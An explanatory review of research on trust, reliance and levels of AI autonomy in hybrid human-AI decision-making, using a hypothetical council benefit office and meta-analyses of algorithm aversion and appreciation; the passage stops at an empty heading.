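# Trust and AI autonomy in hybrid human-AI decision support

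## Trust, reliance and degrees of AI autonomy

In hybrid decision support, a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision. Examples from *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) are hospital alerts that prompt doctors to check a patient for sepsis, and cars that do most of the driving while the driver must stay attentive. Such arrangements differ in AI autonomy, meaning how much of a decision the system makes and carries out without a person's approval. A common claim is that organisations and citizens are less willing to trust an AI the more it decides by itself. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "decides by itself" and "trust" mean, and on whose trust is at issue.

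A hypothetical town council pays part of the rent of tenants on low incomes. Its officials read each claimant's file (tenancy agreement, payslips, bank statements) and decide whether to pay, how much, and when to stop. In the first year, the council buys an AI system that flags files in which the declared income does not match the payroll records, and an official reviews those files and decides what to do. In the second year, the system also recommends whether to pay, reduce or stop the support in every case, but an official still has to sign each decision. In the third year, no signature is needed, and the system's decision takes effect after five working days unless an official objects. In the fourth year, the system decides, changes the payment and sends the letter without any official having to look at the file.

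### Levels and functions of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, an MIT report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation between full human control and full computer control. They wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Researchers now usually quote a later version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. That version starts with no computer help. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the 1978 scale differently, with the person doing the whole job up to the point where the computer carries out the decision.

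| Level | What the computer does | In the benefit office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | An official works through the claim alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen lists every outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two or three outcomes that fit the file |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The system recommends "reduce" (year two) |
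| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The official's signature sets off the new payment (year two, with the payment system connected) |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The decision takes effect after five working days (year three) |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Officials get a list of the day's decisions every evening (year four) |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | An official can look up a decision but receives no list |
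| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the case for reporting | Officials hear only of cases that the system rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Officials hear nothing |

The ten levels differ from one another in more than one way. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the official sees. Levels 7 to 10 give the system the same power over the claimant's rent and differ only in what the staff find out afterwards, so a claimant could not tell from her bank balance which of these levels an office uses.

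The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most to her. If the official is off sick at level 5, no recommendation takes effect and the rent money keeps coming, whereas at level 6 it stops. Up to level 5 the system has an advisory role, in which it recommends and a person decides. From level 7 it has a performative role, in which it makes the decision and carries it out with little or no human intervention. Level 6 is hard to classify because the official formally has the final say, but if he doesn't use it within five days, the system carries out the decision by itself.

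MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a coarser scale in a paper on automation in aviation. It has five modes: no automation, decision support, "consensual AI", "monitored AI" and full automation. In decision support, the system suggests and the person decides and acts. In the consensual mode, the system decides and acts with the person's agreement. The benefit office in its second year could be in either mode, depending on whether the official changes the payment himself or agrees to the system's change. An observer might see the same mouse click in both cases.

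The first year fits none of this well. The system recommends nothing, so as far as the decision goes the office is still at level 1. Yet the system reads every file, and if officials spend their time on the flagged ones, an error in an unflagged file may go unnoticed for years. Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. In the office, acquiring information means pulling in payroll and tenancy records, analysing it means comparing the declared income with the recorded one, choosing means deciding whether to pay, reduce or stop, and acting means altering the payment and posting the letter. In the first year, acquisition and analysis are heavily automated and a human makes the choice. Conversely, officials could collect the facts in interviews and a system could make the choice. An office with no AI may already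 have automated the last function, if a payment run sends out the money once an official has typed in the amount.

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), an engineering paper on adjusting how much an automated system shows its user, argues that the usefulness of automated choosing and acting depends more on well-judged trust than the usefulness of automated acquisition and analysis does. A person must decide whether to comply with a proposed decision, and whether to rely on an automated action. Both choices depend on how far the person trusts the system, and the danger is that they trust a faulty decision. This seems right, but misplaced trust in an analysis can also cost somebody money, as the unflagged files show.

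The levels have many critics, and some would discard them altogether. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan has since said he never intended them as "a prescription for designing automation". Shneiderman (2020) raises a more substantive objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks a one-dimensional list encourages people to assume that every increase in automation reduces human control, and he wants designers to aim for a high degree of both. For example, in the office's fourth year the council might write the rules that the system applies, cap the amount by which it may cut a payment, audit a sample every week and keep a switch that stops it. In a third-year office, two officials might have five days to object to four hundred pending decisions. The third-year office is lower on the scale, but its staff do not seem to have more control. A study that compares "more"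 with "less" AI autonomy therefore has to report which function moved between people and the AI and which controls stayed in place, or its result will be difficult to interpret.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is observable behaviour, such as when the official follows the recommendation or lets the five days pass without objecting. Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to describe how trust leads to reliance. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often don't. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage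 it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

A system's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. For the benefit office, these would include how often the decisions are correct, whether they are correct about equally often for different groups of claimants, and whether anyone can find out why a payment stopped.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the other two. Officials might trust a poor system but not rely on it, because the council's lawyers have told them to settle every claim before they open the recommendation, and they obey. If an excellent system arrives two years after a bad one, staff who remember the bad one might leave the new recommendations unread. The new system is trustworthy, but the staff neither trust it nor rely on it. Reliance alone is perhaps the most common case.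 Everyone in the office knows the system is poor, but management wants a written justification each time an official departs from a recommendation, and with sixty files a day, officials accept nearly everything. Raees and Papangelis (2026) also note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, that someone may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway.

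Researchers call reliance on AI appropriate when people follow the AI where it is right and override it where it is wrong, though they disagree about how to measure this. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. An official who accepts every recommendation from a system that is nearly always right will usually decide correctly, but Raees and Papangelis would not call her reliance appropriate, because she is only complying and not distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones.

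Trust itself can be mistaken in similar ways. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and they use "overtrust" when it exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" when it falls short. They also ask how precisely trust follows differences in capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular parts of a system or to the whole (specificity). Suppose the council's system gets 97 of every 100 salaried claims right, but only 75 of every 100 claims from the self-employed, whose income varies. An official who trusts it equally on both could have the right level of trust on average, but still trust it too little on salaried claims and too much on self-employed ones.

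In a rival definition from 1995, the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This is an intention, which follows from the attitude that Lee and See call trust. *Trust Us* connects the two in a simple model of trust in AI, in which a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk to arrive at trust as an intention. An official whose attitude to a system stays the same may therefore allow it different degrees of autonomy, letting it correct a payment by £4 without checking but refusing to let it stop a family's benefit, because the second decision carries more risk.

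### The official's own autonomy

The term "autonomy" also applies to people. Buijsman and colleagues define human autonomy as the ability to decide and act according to values that are significantly one's own. It requires competence, which includes capacities for practical reasoning such as memory, planning and self-control. It also requires authenticity, which means that the person's motives are her own and not the product of distortion or illegitimate influence. A person can meet both conditions in one area of life but not in another. For example, an official is autonomous in deciding benefit claims if she can judge them well and does so by aims she would recognise as her own.

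There is no reason to expect each step up the ten levels to take exactly as much autonomy from the official as it gives the system. Buijsman and colleagues see a threat to human autonomy even in decision support, where the person formally decides everything. Their main argument is that AI output usually comes without warning signs. A radiologist learns to recognise when an MRI scan is going wrong, for instance because the patient has stopped holding his breath, and pauses the scan. But a bad AI recommendation to stop a benefit usually looks just like a good one, so the official cannot tell when to follow it and when to look harder. This damages her competence even though she keeps full authority to sign.

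They add that skills can fade with disuse and that values can drift. If the council's system sorted the files by how much overpaid money the council could recover, an official might come to think of her job as recovering money without ever deciding that it was. But they do not regard every loss as harmful. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant may have lost nothing that matters. By the same reasoning, the fully automated office of year four might leave its officials with more autonomy than they had in year two, if they now spend their days deciding difficult cases themselves. The official's autonomy therefore has to be assessed separately from the AI's.

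### Who trusts

The discussion so far has mostly concerned the official's trust in the system, but the council and the claimant also have a stake in it. The council is accountable for the decisions, and the claimant has to live with them. The claimant is usually called the decision subject, meaning the person about whom a human or an AI system makes a decision.

Lee and See's definition ties trust to a person's goals and vulnerability, and the three parties here differ widely in both. The official wants to get through her files without making a mistake she could be blamed for. The council wants affordable decisions that hold up before a court and an auditor. The claimant wants her rent paid. The same system may serve the first two and fail the third. If it reduces errors from six claims in a hundred to three, the council has good reason to be satisfied, but a tenant with an unusual lease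 who suspects that her claim is one of the three does not.

They also have different ways of acting on their trust. The official can follow or override a recommendation. The council can buy the system, limit its powers or switch it off. The claimant depends on the system but has no recommendation to accept or reject, and in most cases no say in whether the council uses AI, so it makes little sense to ask whether she relies on it appropriately. She can appeal, complain, vote, or stop applying for money she is entitled to. Her attitude may be about the council rather than the AI, since she may trust the council to have chosen a decent system or distrust everything it buys. A finding about officials therefore can't be assumed to apply to claimants without further evidence.

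### The claim in two parts

The claim that AI autonomy costs trust contains two predictions, and they need different tests.

The first concerns authority that people grant beforehand. It predicts that, for the same task, accuracy and stakes, fewer people will accept an arrangement the more of the decision it hands to the AI. One could test this by describing the second-year office to one group and the fourth-year office to another, keeping the rest of the description the same, and asking whether they would accept it. The prediction would be wrong if people accepted the fourth-year office at least as often. Keeping everything else the same is difficult because, in a real council, the fourth-year system would also be newer and more accurate, and would have fewer staff around it. Simply comparing opinion across the years therefore could not isolate the effect of autonomy.

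The second prediction is about how people behave once the system has the authority. If people trust a more autonomous system less and act accordingly, officials should check and overrule it more, councils should supervise it more closely, and claimants should contest its decisions more often. However, an office might strongly oppose the fourth-year system during the consultation, then stop looking at its decisions within a month of its introduction. In that case, the first prediction would hold but the second would fail.

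Lee and See begin their review with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation. Lee and See call the first kind of failure misuse and the second disuse. These are single cases from other kinds of automation, and they cannot show which failure becomes more common as a system gains authority.

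Even a clear drop in acceptance between year two and year four would not by itself show that people trust the system less. In year two an official can stop a wrong recommendation before it affects the claimant's rent, but by year four nobody is there to do so, and the same error rate carries a larger risk. On the model in *Trust Us*, people could therefore become less willing to accept the system while thinking as well of it as before. Some might also believe that it decides accurately but still think a human should decide whether a family keeps its home. A test of the first prediction that records only yes or no cannot distinguish these people from those who distrust the system. The second prediction is also hard to test, because an official who objects to nothing for a month may have stopped reading the files, or the system may have made no mistakes. Telling which is true requires knowing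 the correct decision on each file.

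## How handing the decision to the AI affects acceptance

Much of the evidence on the first prediction comes from experiments that compare people's reactions to an AI and to a human doing the same task. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 such results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. Its outcome is acceptance, which is broader than trust because it combines favourable attitudes towards an AI with decisions to use it.

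### Advice and action across 136 studies

For each result, Li and colleagues calculated an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (mean acceptance of the AI − mean acceptance of the human) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their mean, and the pooled standard deviation combines the spread in the two groups. A negative d means that people preferred the human. Suppose people rate an AI at 4.7 on a seven-point scale and a human official at 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The AI's rating is 0.3 points lower, or 0.15 standard deviations, so d is −0.15.

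This is also the overall result of the meta-analysis, though the effect is small (d = −0.15, 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.08). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who judged the AI would give the more favourable answer about 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Results also varied widely around the average. Individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and the middle half lay between −0.425 and 0.260, so in a fair number of experiments people preferred the AI. Li and colleagues attribute 93.3% of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to sampling error.

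To find out which differences mattered, they coded each result for features of the AI, the task, the participants and the research method, and estimated how d changed with each feature while the others stayed constant. One feature was whether the AI's role was advisory or performative, a distinction they took from earlier work, including Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl's (2020) review of 84 experiments, *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms*. Of the 287 results, 134 were about advisory AI and 153 about performative AI. There was no category in between for an arrangement like the benefit office's third year.

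The table gives some of the coefficients from the full model. The ranges follow from the standard errors that Li and colleagues report.

| Feature | Results with this feature | Change in d | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI has a performative role | 153 | −0.335 | −0.46 to −0.21 |
| People see the AI as more capable than humans | 21 | 0.475 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| User is highly involved | 44 | 0.048 | −0.13 to 0.23 |
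| Task involves a moral decision | 76 | −0.204 | −0.38 to −0.03 |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | 44 | −0.228 | −0.42 to −0.04 |

People accepted performative AI less than advisory AI, which supports the first prediction. The estimated size of this penalty depends on which other features the model adjusts for. When role is the only feature in the model, its coefficient is −0.171, about half as large as when other features are included. The performative systems in these studies apparently tended to have other features, or to appear in other conditions, that made people more favourable to them, which partly hid the effect of role.

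Superior capability has a larger coefficient than role, but it rests on only 21 results and the two ranges overlap in size, so this isn't enough to conclude that capability matters more. Still, superior capability seems able to make up for a performative role. The model adds effects together, so a performative AI that people know to be better than a human would score 0.14 higher than an advisory AI without that reputation. The benefit office's AI would also score lower for making moral decisions with sensitive data, but by the same amount every year, since the task doesn't change when the official stops signing.

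The coefficient for human involvement is close to zero, although involving people should help if they dislike handing over a decision. Li and colleagues define involvement broadly, from typing in data to overseeing the system and adjusting how it works. They expected involvement to put off people who want a tool that saves them effort, and to reassure people who see the AI as an agent and want some control over it. The two reactions may have cancelled out. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a right to veto, which gives a person power over the outcome and may require very little work.

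Li and colleagues tell companies that people are 9.36% more likely to accept advisory AI. Their coefficient of 0.335 corresponds to a chance of about 59% that a randomly chosen response to an advisory AI is more favourable than one to a performative AI, and 9.36 is the number of percentage points by which that chance exceeds 50%. A council therefore could not infer from the figure that nine more people in every hundred would accept a system that only advised.

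It is also unclear how much of the penalty the role itself causes. Experiments usually assigned participants at random to judge either the AI or the human, but researchers chose whether to study performative AI. If they tended to study performative AI in surgery or driving and advisory AI in choosing films, the coefficient could partly reflect people's fear of surgical errors. Li and colleagues adjusted for several differences between tasks, including moral relevance, but not for how badly a mistake would hurt the participant. Only 7 of the 287 results came from real-world settings.

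The effect size d is also hard to interpret because it depends on what the human in each comparison could do. If both the AI and the human decide alone, participants give up the decision either way, and d measures only whether they mind more when a machine makes it. If the AI decides and the human only advises, d also includes any reluctance to give up the decision at all. The meta-analysis gives one coefficient for the AI's role, so it cannot separate these reactions.

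It is also unclear whether the penalty of 0.335 applies to officials. When Li and colleagues split the results by setting, most features of the AI, including its role, affected acceptance mainly among consumers and much less in professional settings such as courts, so the penalty probably shouldn't be applied to an organisation's own staff. Li and colleagues speculate that consumers care more because the data are more personal to them.

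### Varying control and benefit separately

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) varied control experimentally to test whether it affects people's preferences. In three experiments, each with about 210 people, participants saw a human expert and an algorithm side by side and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Each option either left the final decision to the participant or made the decision and carried it out automatically. Each also offered either a high or a low benefit. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the sixteen resulting combinations.

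In the first experiment, British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. The expected return was 3% or 21%, and in the version without control, the money would leave their bank account automatically. The second experiment used the same returns but gave each participant £1 to invest. Anyone who picked an option with control could then confirm or abort the purchase. In the third experiment, participants imagined a dating service that chose a partner for them with 75% or 95% accuracy.

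Schaap and colleagues report the effects as eta-squared (η²), the share of the total variation in participants' answers that is associated with one feature.

| Feature | Imagined investment | Investment of £1 | Dating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit from the algorithm | 0.255 | 0.248 | 0.101 |
| Benefit from the human expert | 0.201 | 0.214 | 0.075 |
| Control over the algorithm's decision | 0.014 | 0.005 (not significant) | 0.148 |
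| Control over the human expert's decision | 0.020 | below 0.001 (not significant) | 0.133 |

In the imagined investment, the algorithm's expected return accounts for about a quarter of the variation in people's answers, and control over its decision accounts for 1.4%. A high return moved the average answer 2.4 points towards the algorithm, from 2.57 to 4.97, while having the final say over its decision moved it half a point, from 3.49 to 3.99.

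Control had no significant effect when real money was involved. Schaap and colleagues conclude that control is unimportant when the stakes are real, but the stake was a single pound they had just given the participant. The estimates of 0.014 and 0.005 are also too close to show that real money made people care less about control than in the imagined case.

In dating, by contrast, having the final say over the algorithm's choice moved people 1.7 points towards it, and higher accuracy moved them 1.3 points. Control mattered somewhat more than accuracy, at least for these two levels of accuracy. Eta-squared depends on how large a contrast the researchers choose, and a 21% return is seven times a 3% return. If the investors had been choosing between returns of 10% and 11%, control might have mattered more there too. But the choice of returns does not easily explain why the effect of control,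 in points, was more than three times as large in dating as in the imagined investment.

Participants cared about control over the human expert's decision roughly as much as about control over the algorithm's. In the dating experiment, their average preference was 3.11 when neither the matchmaker nor the algorithm gave them the final say and 3.10 when both did, slightly on the human side of the midpoint of 4. Participants disliked having someone else decide whom they would meet, but losing the final say did not make the algorithm less attractive relative to the matchmaker.

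This result counts against the claim that AI autonomy in itself reduces acceptance. If people objected specifically to a machine having the authority, their preference for the human should have grown when both options decided alone. Participants in the meta-analysis may often have known less about the AI. Schaap and colleagues argue that many earlier experiments told people too little about how well the algorithm performed, or told them more about the human, which may lead people to wrongly assume that the algorithm is worse. That assumption could especially reduce acceptance of a system that acts alone, because nobody would be there to catch its errors. In the three experiments here, participants knew the expected benefit of both options, so they had less to guess about.

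### Letting people change the result a little

Giving people a small amount of control over an algorithm's forecasts may be enough to make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants with incentives to forecast well chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The preference for a modifiable algorithm held in all three studies, even when participants could make only severely limited changes.

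This suggests that acceptance does not fall steadily as the AI's share of the decision grows. Someone who can adjust a forecast only slightly has given up most of the decision, but seems to mind much less than someone who has given up all of it. In the benefit office, officials might accept a system that calculates every payment if they can change the amount by up to £10. The council would gain if the system were better than its officials, as the algorithm was in the forecasting studies. If the system were poor, being able to make £10 changes could still lead officials to accept it, but would not let them correct a serious mistake.

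The finding seems to contradict the near-zero coefficient for human involvement in the meta-analysis. An experiment on correcting AI errors offers a possible explanation. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed 107 people three rounds of images with boxes that a simulated system had drawn around human faces. Some participants only said whether each result was right, while others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, but participants who had corrected the boxes took a more negative view of how it had changed. The researchers think these participants remembered the errors better because they had spent time on them.

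The abstract also reports lower trust among people who gave feedback, but in this experiment the trust ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. In two further experiments, participants adjusted a list of words that the system had used to identify the topic of a text. Which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, and Honeycutt and colleagues found no effect of the kind of feedback on trust or perceived accuracy in this task. Perhaps involvement helps when people can bring a result, such as a forecast, closer to their own judgement, but not when they have to correct obvious mistakes.

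### A shortlist from a person, a system or both

A person other than the one who receives the advice can also take part in the decision. In *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) asked participants to imagine that they were personnel managers choosing among 103 applicants. To reduce their work, participants received a shortlist of twelve, with photographs and short profiles. Depending on the group, the shortlist came from a human resources employee, an automated system, or the two working together. A second experiment used the same design for choosing employees to receive a bonus.

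On a five-point scale, participants trusted the automated system less than the human employee, by 0.72 points for applicants and 0.55 points for bonuses when the list was balanced between men and women. They trusted the hybrid of the two about as much as the employee. But they were not told how the employee and the system divided the work, so the employee could have read every application or just forwarded the list.

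Participants in the hybrid group also rated the employee and the system separately. Pairing the two did not raise their trust in the system or lower their trust in the employee. Apparently they judged the partnership mainly by its human member. Kares and colleagues see this as an opportunity for organisations that want to use automated tools, but they also warn that people may examine such tools less closely when a human is involved, even though human involvement does not guarantee a better decision.

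Despite the difference in trust, participants did not reject the shortlists at significantly different rates. For applicants, they rejected 35.5% of the lists from the employee, 38.7% of those from the system and 36.7% of those from the hybrid. For bonuses, the figures were 26.5%, 21.9% and 30.0%, respectively. One reason could be that participants needed little trust in whoever compiled the list, because they had the twelve profiles in front of them and could see that everyone on it met the requirements. A company that counts only accepted lists would therefore not notice a loss of trust.

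Some participants received a balanced list of six men and six women, and others received a list of mostly men. Those who received the mostly male list considered it less fair and trusted its source less, by about half a point in both experiments. They also rejected it more often, but not by enough to rule out chance. Kares and colleagues found no significant difference in these reactions between employee, system and hybrid. They had expected people to punish a human more harshly for apparent bias, reasoning that people do not expect machines to understand social norms.

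Despite this result, the source of a bias may still make a difference. The experiments had 170 and 154 participants, fewer than the 191 the researchers had aimed for, and the estimates of any difference are imprecise. In the first experiment, the bias could have reduced trust in the system by anywhere from 0.44 points more to 0.85 points less than it reduced trust in the employee. Most of the participants were psychology students, and each saw only one list. A personnel manager who received a mostly male shortlist from the same system every month might well react differently.

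### Why people might resist

Li and colleagues suggest that a performative AI makes people uneasy because they lose control, and threatens their sense of competence because it seems to replace them. Both explanations come from earlier research, and Li and colleagues did not measure either one in their meta-analysis.

Loss of control is the explanation with the best experimental support. Participants in the dating experiment wanted the final say, and forecasters were more willing to use an algorithm they could adjust. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Kares's participants trusted the automated system less than the employee even though they could reject either shortlist just as easily. The reluctance to give up control is also not specific to AI, since daters were equally reluctant to let a human matchmaker decide for them. How much control people want seems to depend on what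 they are deciding. An investor mainly wants a good return and can let someone else decide how to get it, whereas choosing whom to meet may be part of what a person wants from dating.

The participants in all of these experiments were people who would use the AI or delegate to it. A benefit claimant has no control over the decision to begin with, so at most she loses the chance to deal with an official she might have persuaded. If citizens object to automated decisions by public bodies, it is probably for reasons other than losing control.

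The threat to competence is much harder to assess. It should be strongest among professionals whose skill the AI replaces, but in the meta-analysis the AI's role mattered less in professional settings than among consumers. This evidence is only indirect, because many people who judge a professional task in an experiment do not do that job. The forecasting studies fit the competence explanation somewhat better, because participants chose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and making a small adjustment may have let them feel that they had contributed something. But the adjustment would equally have given them a feeling of control, so the result does not favour either explanation. In the investment experiments, few participants worked in finance, and most had no professional reputation as investors to protect. A proper test would need people such as benefit officials, who could lose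 both status and work to the system.

People may also fear errors for which no one will be held accountable. The high trust in hybrid shortlists is consistent with this, because a human employee can be held accountable even if the system did most of the work. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, but this could be because they expect the algorithm to repeat it. If a lack of accountability were the main worry, one might expect the mostly male shortlist to damage trust in the system more than trust in the employee, but Kares and colleagues found no sign of this. Acceptance in the meta-analysis was also not significantly lower for tasks whose outcome affected people other than the user. None of these experiments varied who would have to explain a mistake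 or bear the consequences, so the explanation remains largely untested.

The remaining explanation is that people doubt whether a machine can account for the individual case. Kares and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought humans could judge a person as a whole, while machines reduced the person to a few measurable qualities. Schaap and colleagues report that Longoni and others (2019) found patients rejected AI because they worried it would neglect what was unique about them. This explanation fits well with the slight preference for a human in dating and the lack of one in investing. It also fits with the importance of control in dating, since control lets someone refuse a match if she thinks the matchmaker has misunderstood her.

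Kares and colleagues expected people to prefer a system for awarding bonuses, where a few clear rules might suffice, and a human for selecting applicants. Participants instead trusted the system less than the human in both cases. The two tasks may have been too similar to test the idea, because in each the participants saw two written descriptions and two numbers for every candidate. For selecting applicants, they also rated the system's ability about half a point lower than the human's, which could mean that they doubted its ability to understand individuals or its competence in general.

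A council could address a general doubt about its system's competence by publishing how often the system decides correctly. This would do less to reassure a tenant who worries that the system will misjudge her unusual lease, because the overall figure can be high even if the system often gets rare cases like hers wrong. She could have good reason to want an official to read her file even if she accepts that the system makes fewer mistakes overall than officials do.

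## How people weigh automated advice

An AI that advises changes a decision only as far as a person accepts its advice. How far people accept it matters for both predictions about autonomy. If people discount an AI that only advises, losing authority to it cannot explain all of their reluctance. And judging whether officials rely too much or too little on a more autonomous system requires some measure of how much they should have relied on it.

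### Moving towards the advice

Researchers mostly study this with a procedure that they took over from work on human advisers, the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer, for which she is responsible. If the answers are numbers, the researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

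Suppose an official in the benefit office estimates a self-employed claimant's monthly income at £1,200. The system's estimate is £1,600, and the official changes hers to £1,300. She has moved £100 of the £400 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the system, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure. If the two original estimates were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, a weight of 0.5 would serve her best on average.

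The measure is undefined when the advice matches the official's first answer, although such advice might well make her more confident. It also doesn't show whether she was right to change her answer. If the claimant actually earned £1,150, the official would have done better to ignore the system.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the weight of advice to test the common view that people distrust algorithms. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. But they gave too little weight to advice in general.

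Four years earlier, Dietvorst and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. They also had access to a statistical model built on the same kind of data. Before the forecasts that counted, one group saw the model make fifteen forecasts and learned the true result each time, a second group made fifteen forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in ten further rounds, which paid $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

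The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. But people who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

Part of the conflict with Logg and colleagues comes from the use of different measures. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.3 and a human adviser a weight of 0.2 shows algorithm appreciation. But if she has to pick one forecaster for all ten rounds, she might well pick herself, because at a weight of 0.3 her final answer is still closer to her own estimate than to the algorithm's. People faced less of an all-or-nothing choice in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, where they could adjust the algorithm's forecasts.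 Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024) similarly argue in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* that researchers across the field have lacked a shared understanding of what aversion and appreciation mean. They distinguish four kinds of experiment, according to whether people evaluate algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination of these.

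The form of the choice can't explain everything, though, because the control group in the admissions study faced the same choice and was more willing to pick the model. Seeing errors also made a difference. That should worry a council, whose officials may see little besides errors, because claimants appeal against decisions they think are wrong but rarely report that a payment was correct.

### Capability and the need for personal treatment

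Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a more ambitious reconciliation in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They argue that people prefer an AI to a human only if they see the AI as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of the individual; otherwise, they prefer the human.

A positive d in the table means people preferred the AI. Qin and colleagues checked their result in several ways. The middle columns divide the 414 comparisons at the median rating for capability and for personalisation. The last column uses a different dividing line and leaves out eight outliers.

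| Type of decision | d, divided at the median | 95% range | d, without outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI more capable, personalisation not needed | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 | 0.27 |
| AI more capable, personalisation needed | −0.36 | −0.53 to −0.20 | −0.43 |
| AI less capable, personalisation needed | −0.40 | −0.59 to −0.22 | −0.36 |
| AI less capable, personalisation not needed | −0.70 | −0.99 to −0.41 | −0.47 |

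On average the rule holds. Only decisions that meet both conditions have a positive d, and it stays positive however Qin and colleagues divide the data. They also tried combining these ratings with ratings of how analytical or emotional a task was, or replacing them with those ratings, but none of the alternative pairs predicted appreciation. However, decisions that fail only on capability have the lowest d, so the effects of the two conditions don't simply add up. If they did, decisions that fail on both conditions would have the lowest d.

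The rule is much less useful for predicting a single case. For decisions that meet both conditions, Qin and colleagues expect 80% of true effects to lie between −0.26 and 0.66, so a fair number of studies would still find that people prefer the human.

Qin's account also only partly explains the admissions study. Participants who saw the model outperform them had good evidence that it was more capable, yet they lost confidence in it. The account can accommodate this result because its condition concerns perceived capability, which fell before people turned away from the model. But the account's two conditions don't explain why perceived capability fell when the evidence was favourable. Perhaps people compare an algorithm with perfection and a human with other humans.

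Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers' responses to AI and found an average aversion of d = −0.21, based on 440 effect sizes and 76,142 participants. This is close to the −0.15 that Li and colleagues found for acceptance. Zehnle and colleagues, too, think the average hides a lot of variation. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. They became less negative over the years, especially when people judged the AI's competence or performance, and the aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies.

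Qin's result may be out of date, because the newest article in that meta-analysis is from 2022. If people now think AI is more capable than they did then, many decisions may have moved from the bottom rows of the table to the top ones. The remaining aversion should then mostly concern decisions that people want tailored to them. This fits the trend that Zehnle and colleagues report, but it is a guess until someone repeats the analysis with newer studies.

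The two meta-analyses contradict each other on robots. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), a press release about Qin's work, people were more favourable to tangible robots than to intangible algorithms. By contrast, Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to embodied AI such as robots. The pooled studies differ, and the conflict may arise because people like restaurant robots more than robot cars, but neither finding looks safe to generalise.

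For the benefit office, the need for personal treatment is probably the harder condition to meet. An official may see a rent claim as applying rules to payslips, while the claimant sees a decision about her home. The same system could then meet both conditions for the official but only one for the claimant.

### Why agreement does not measure good use

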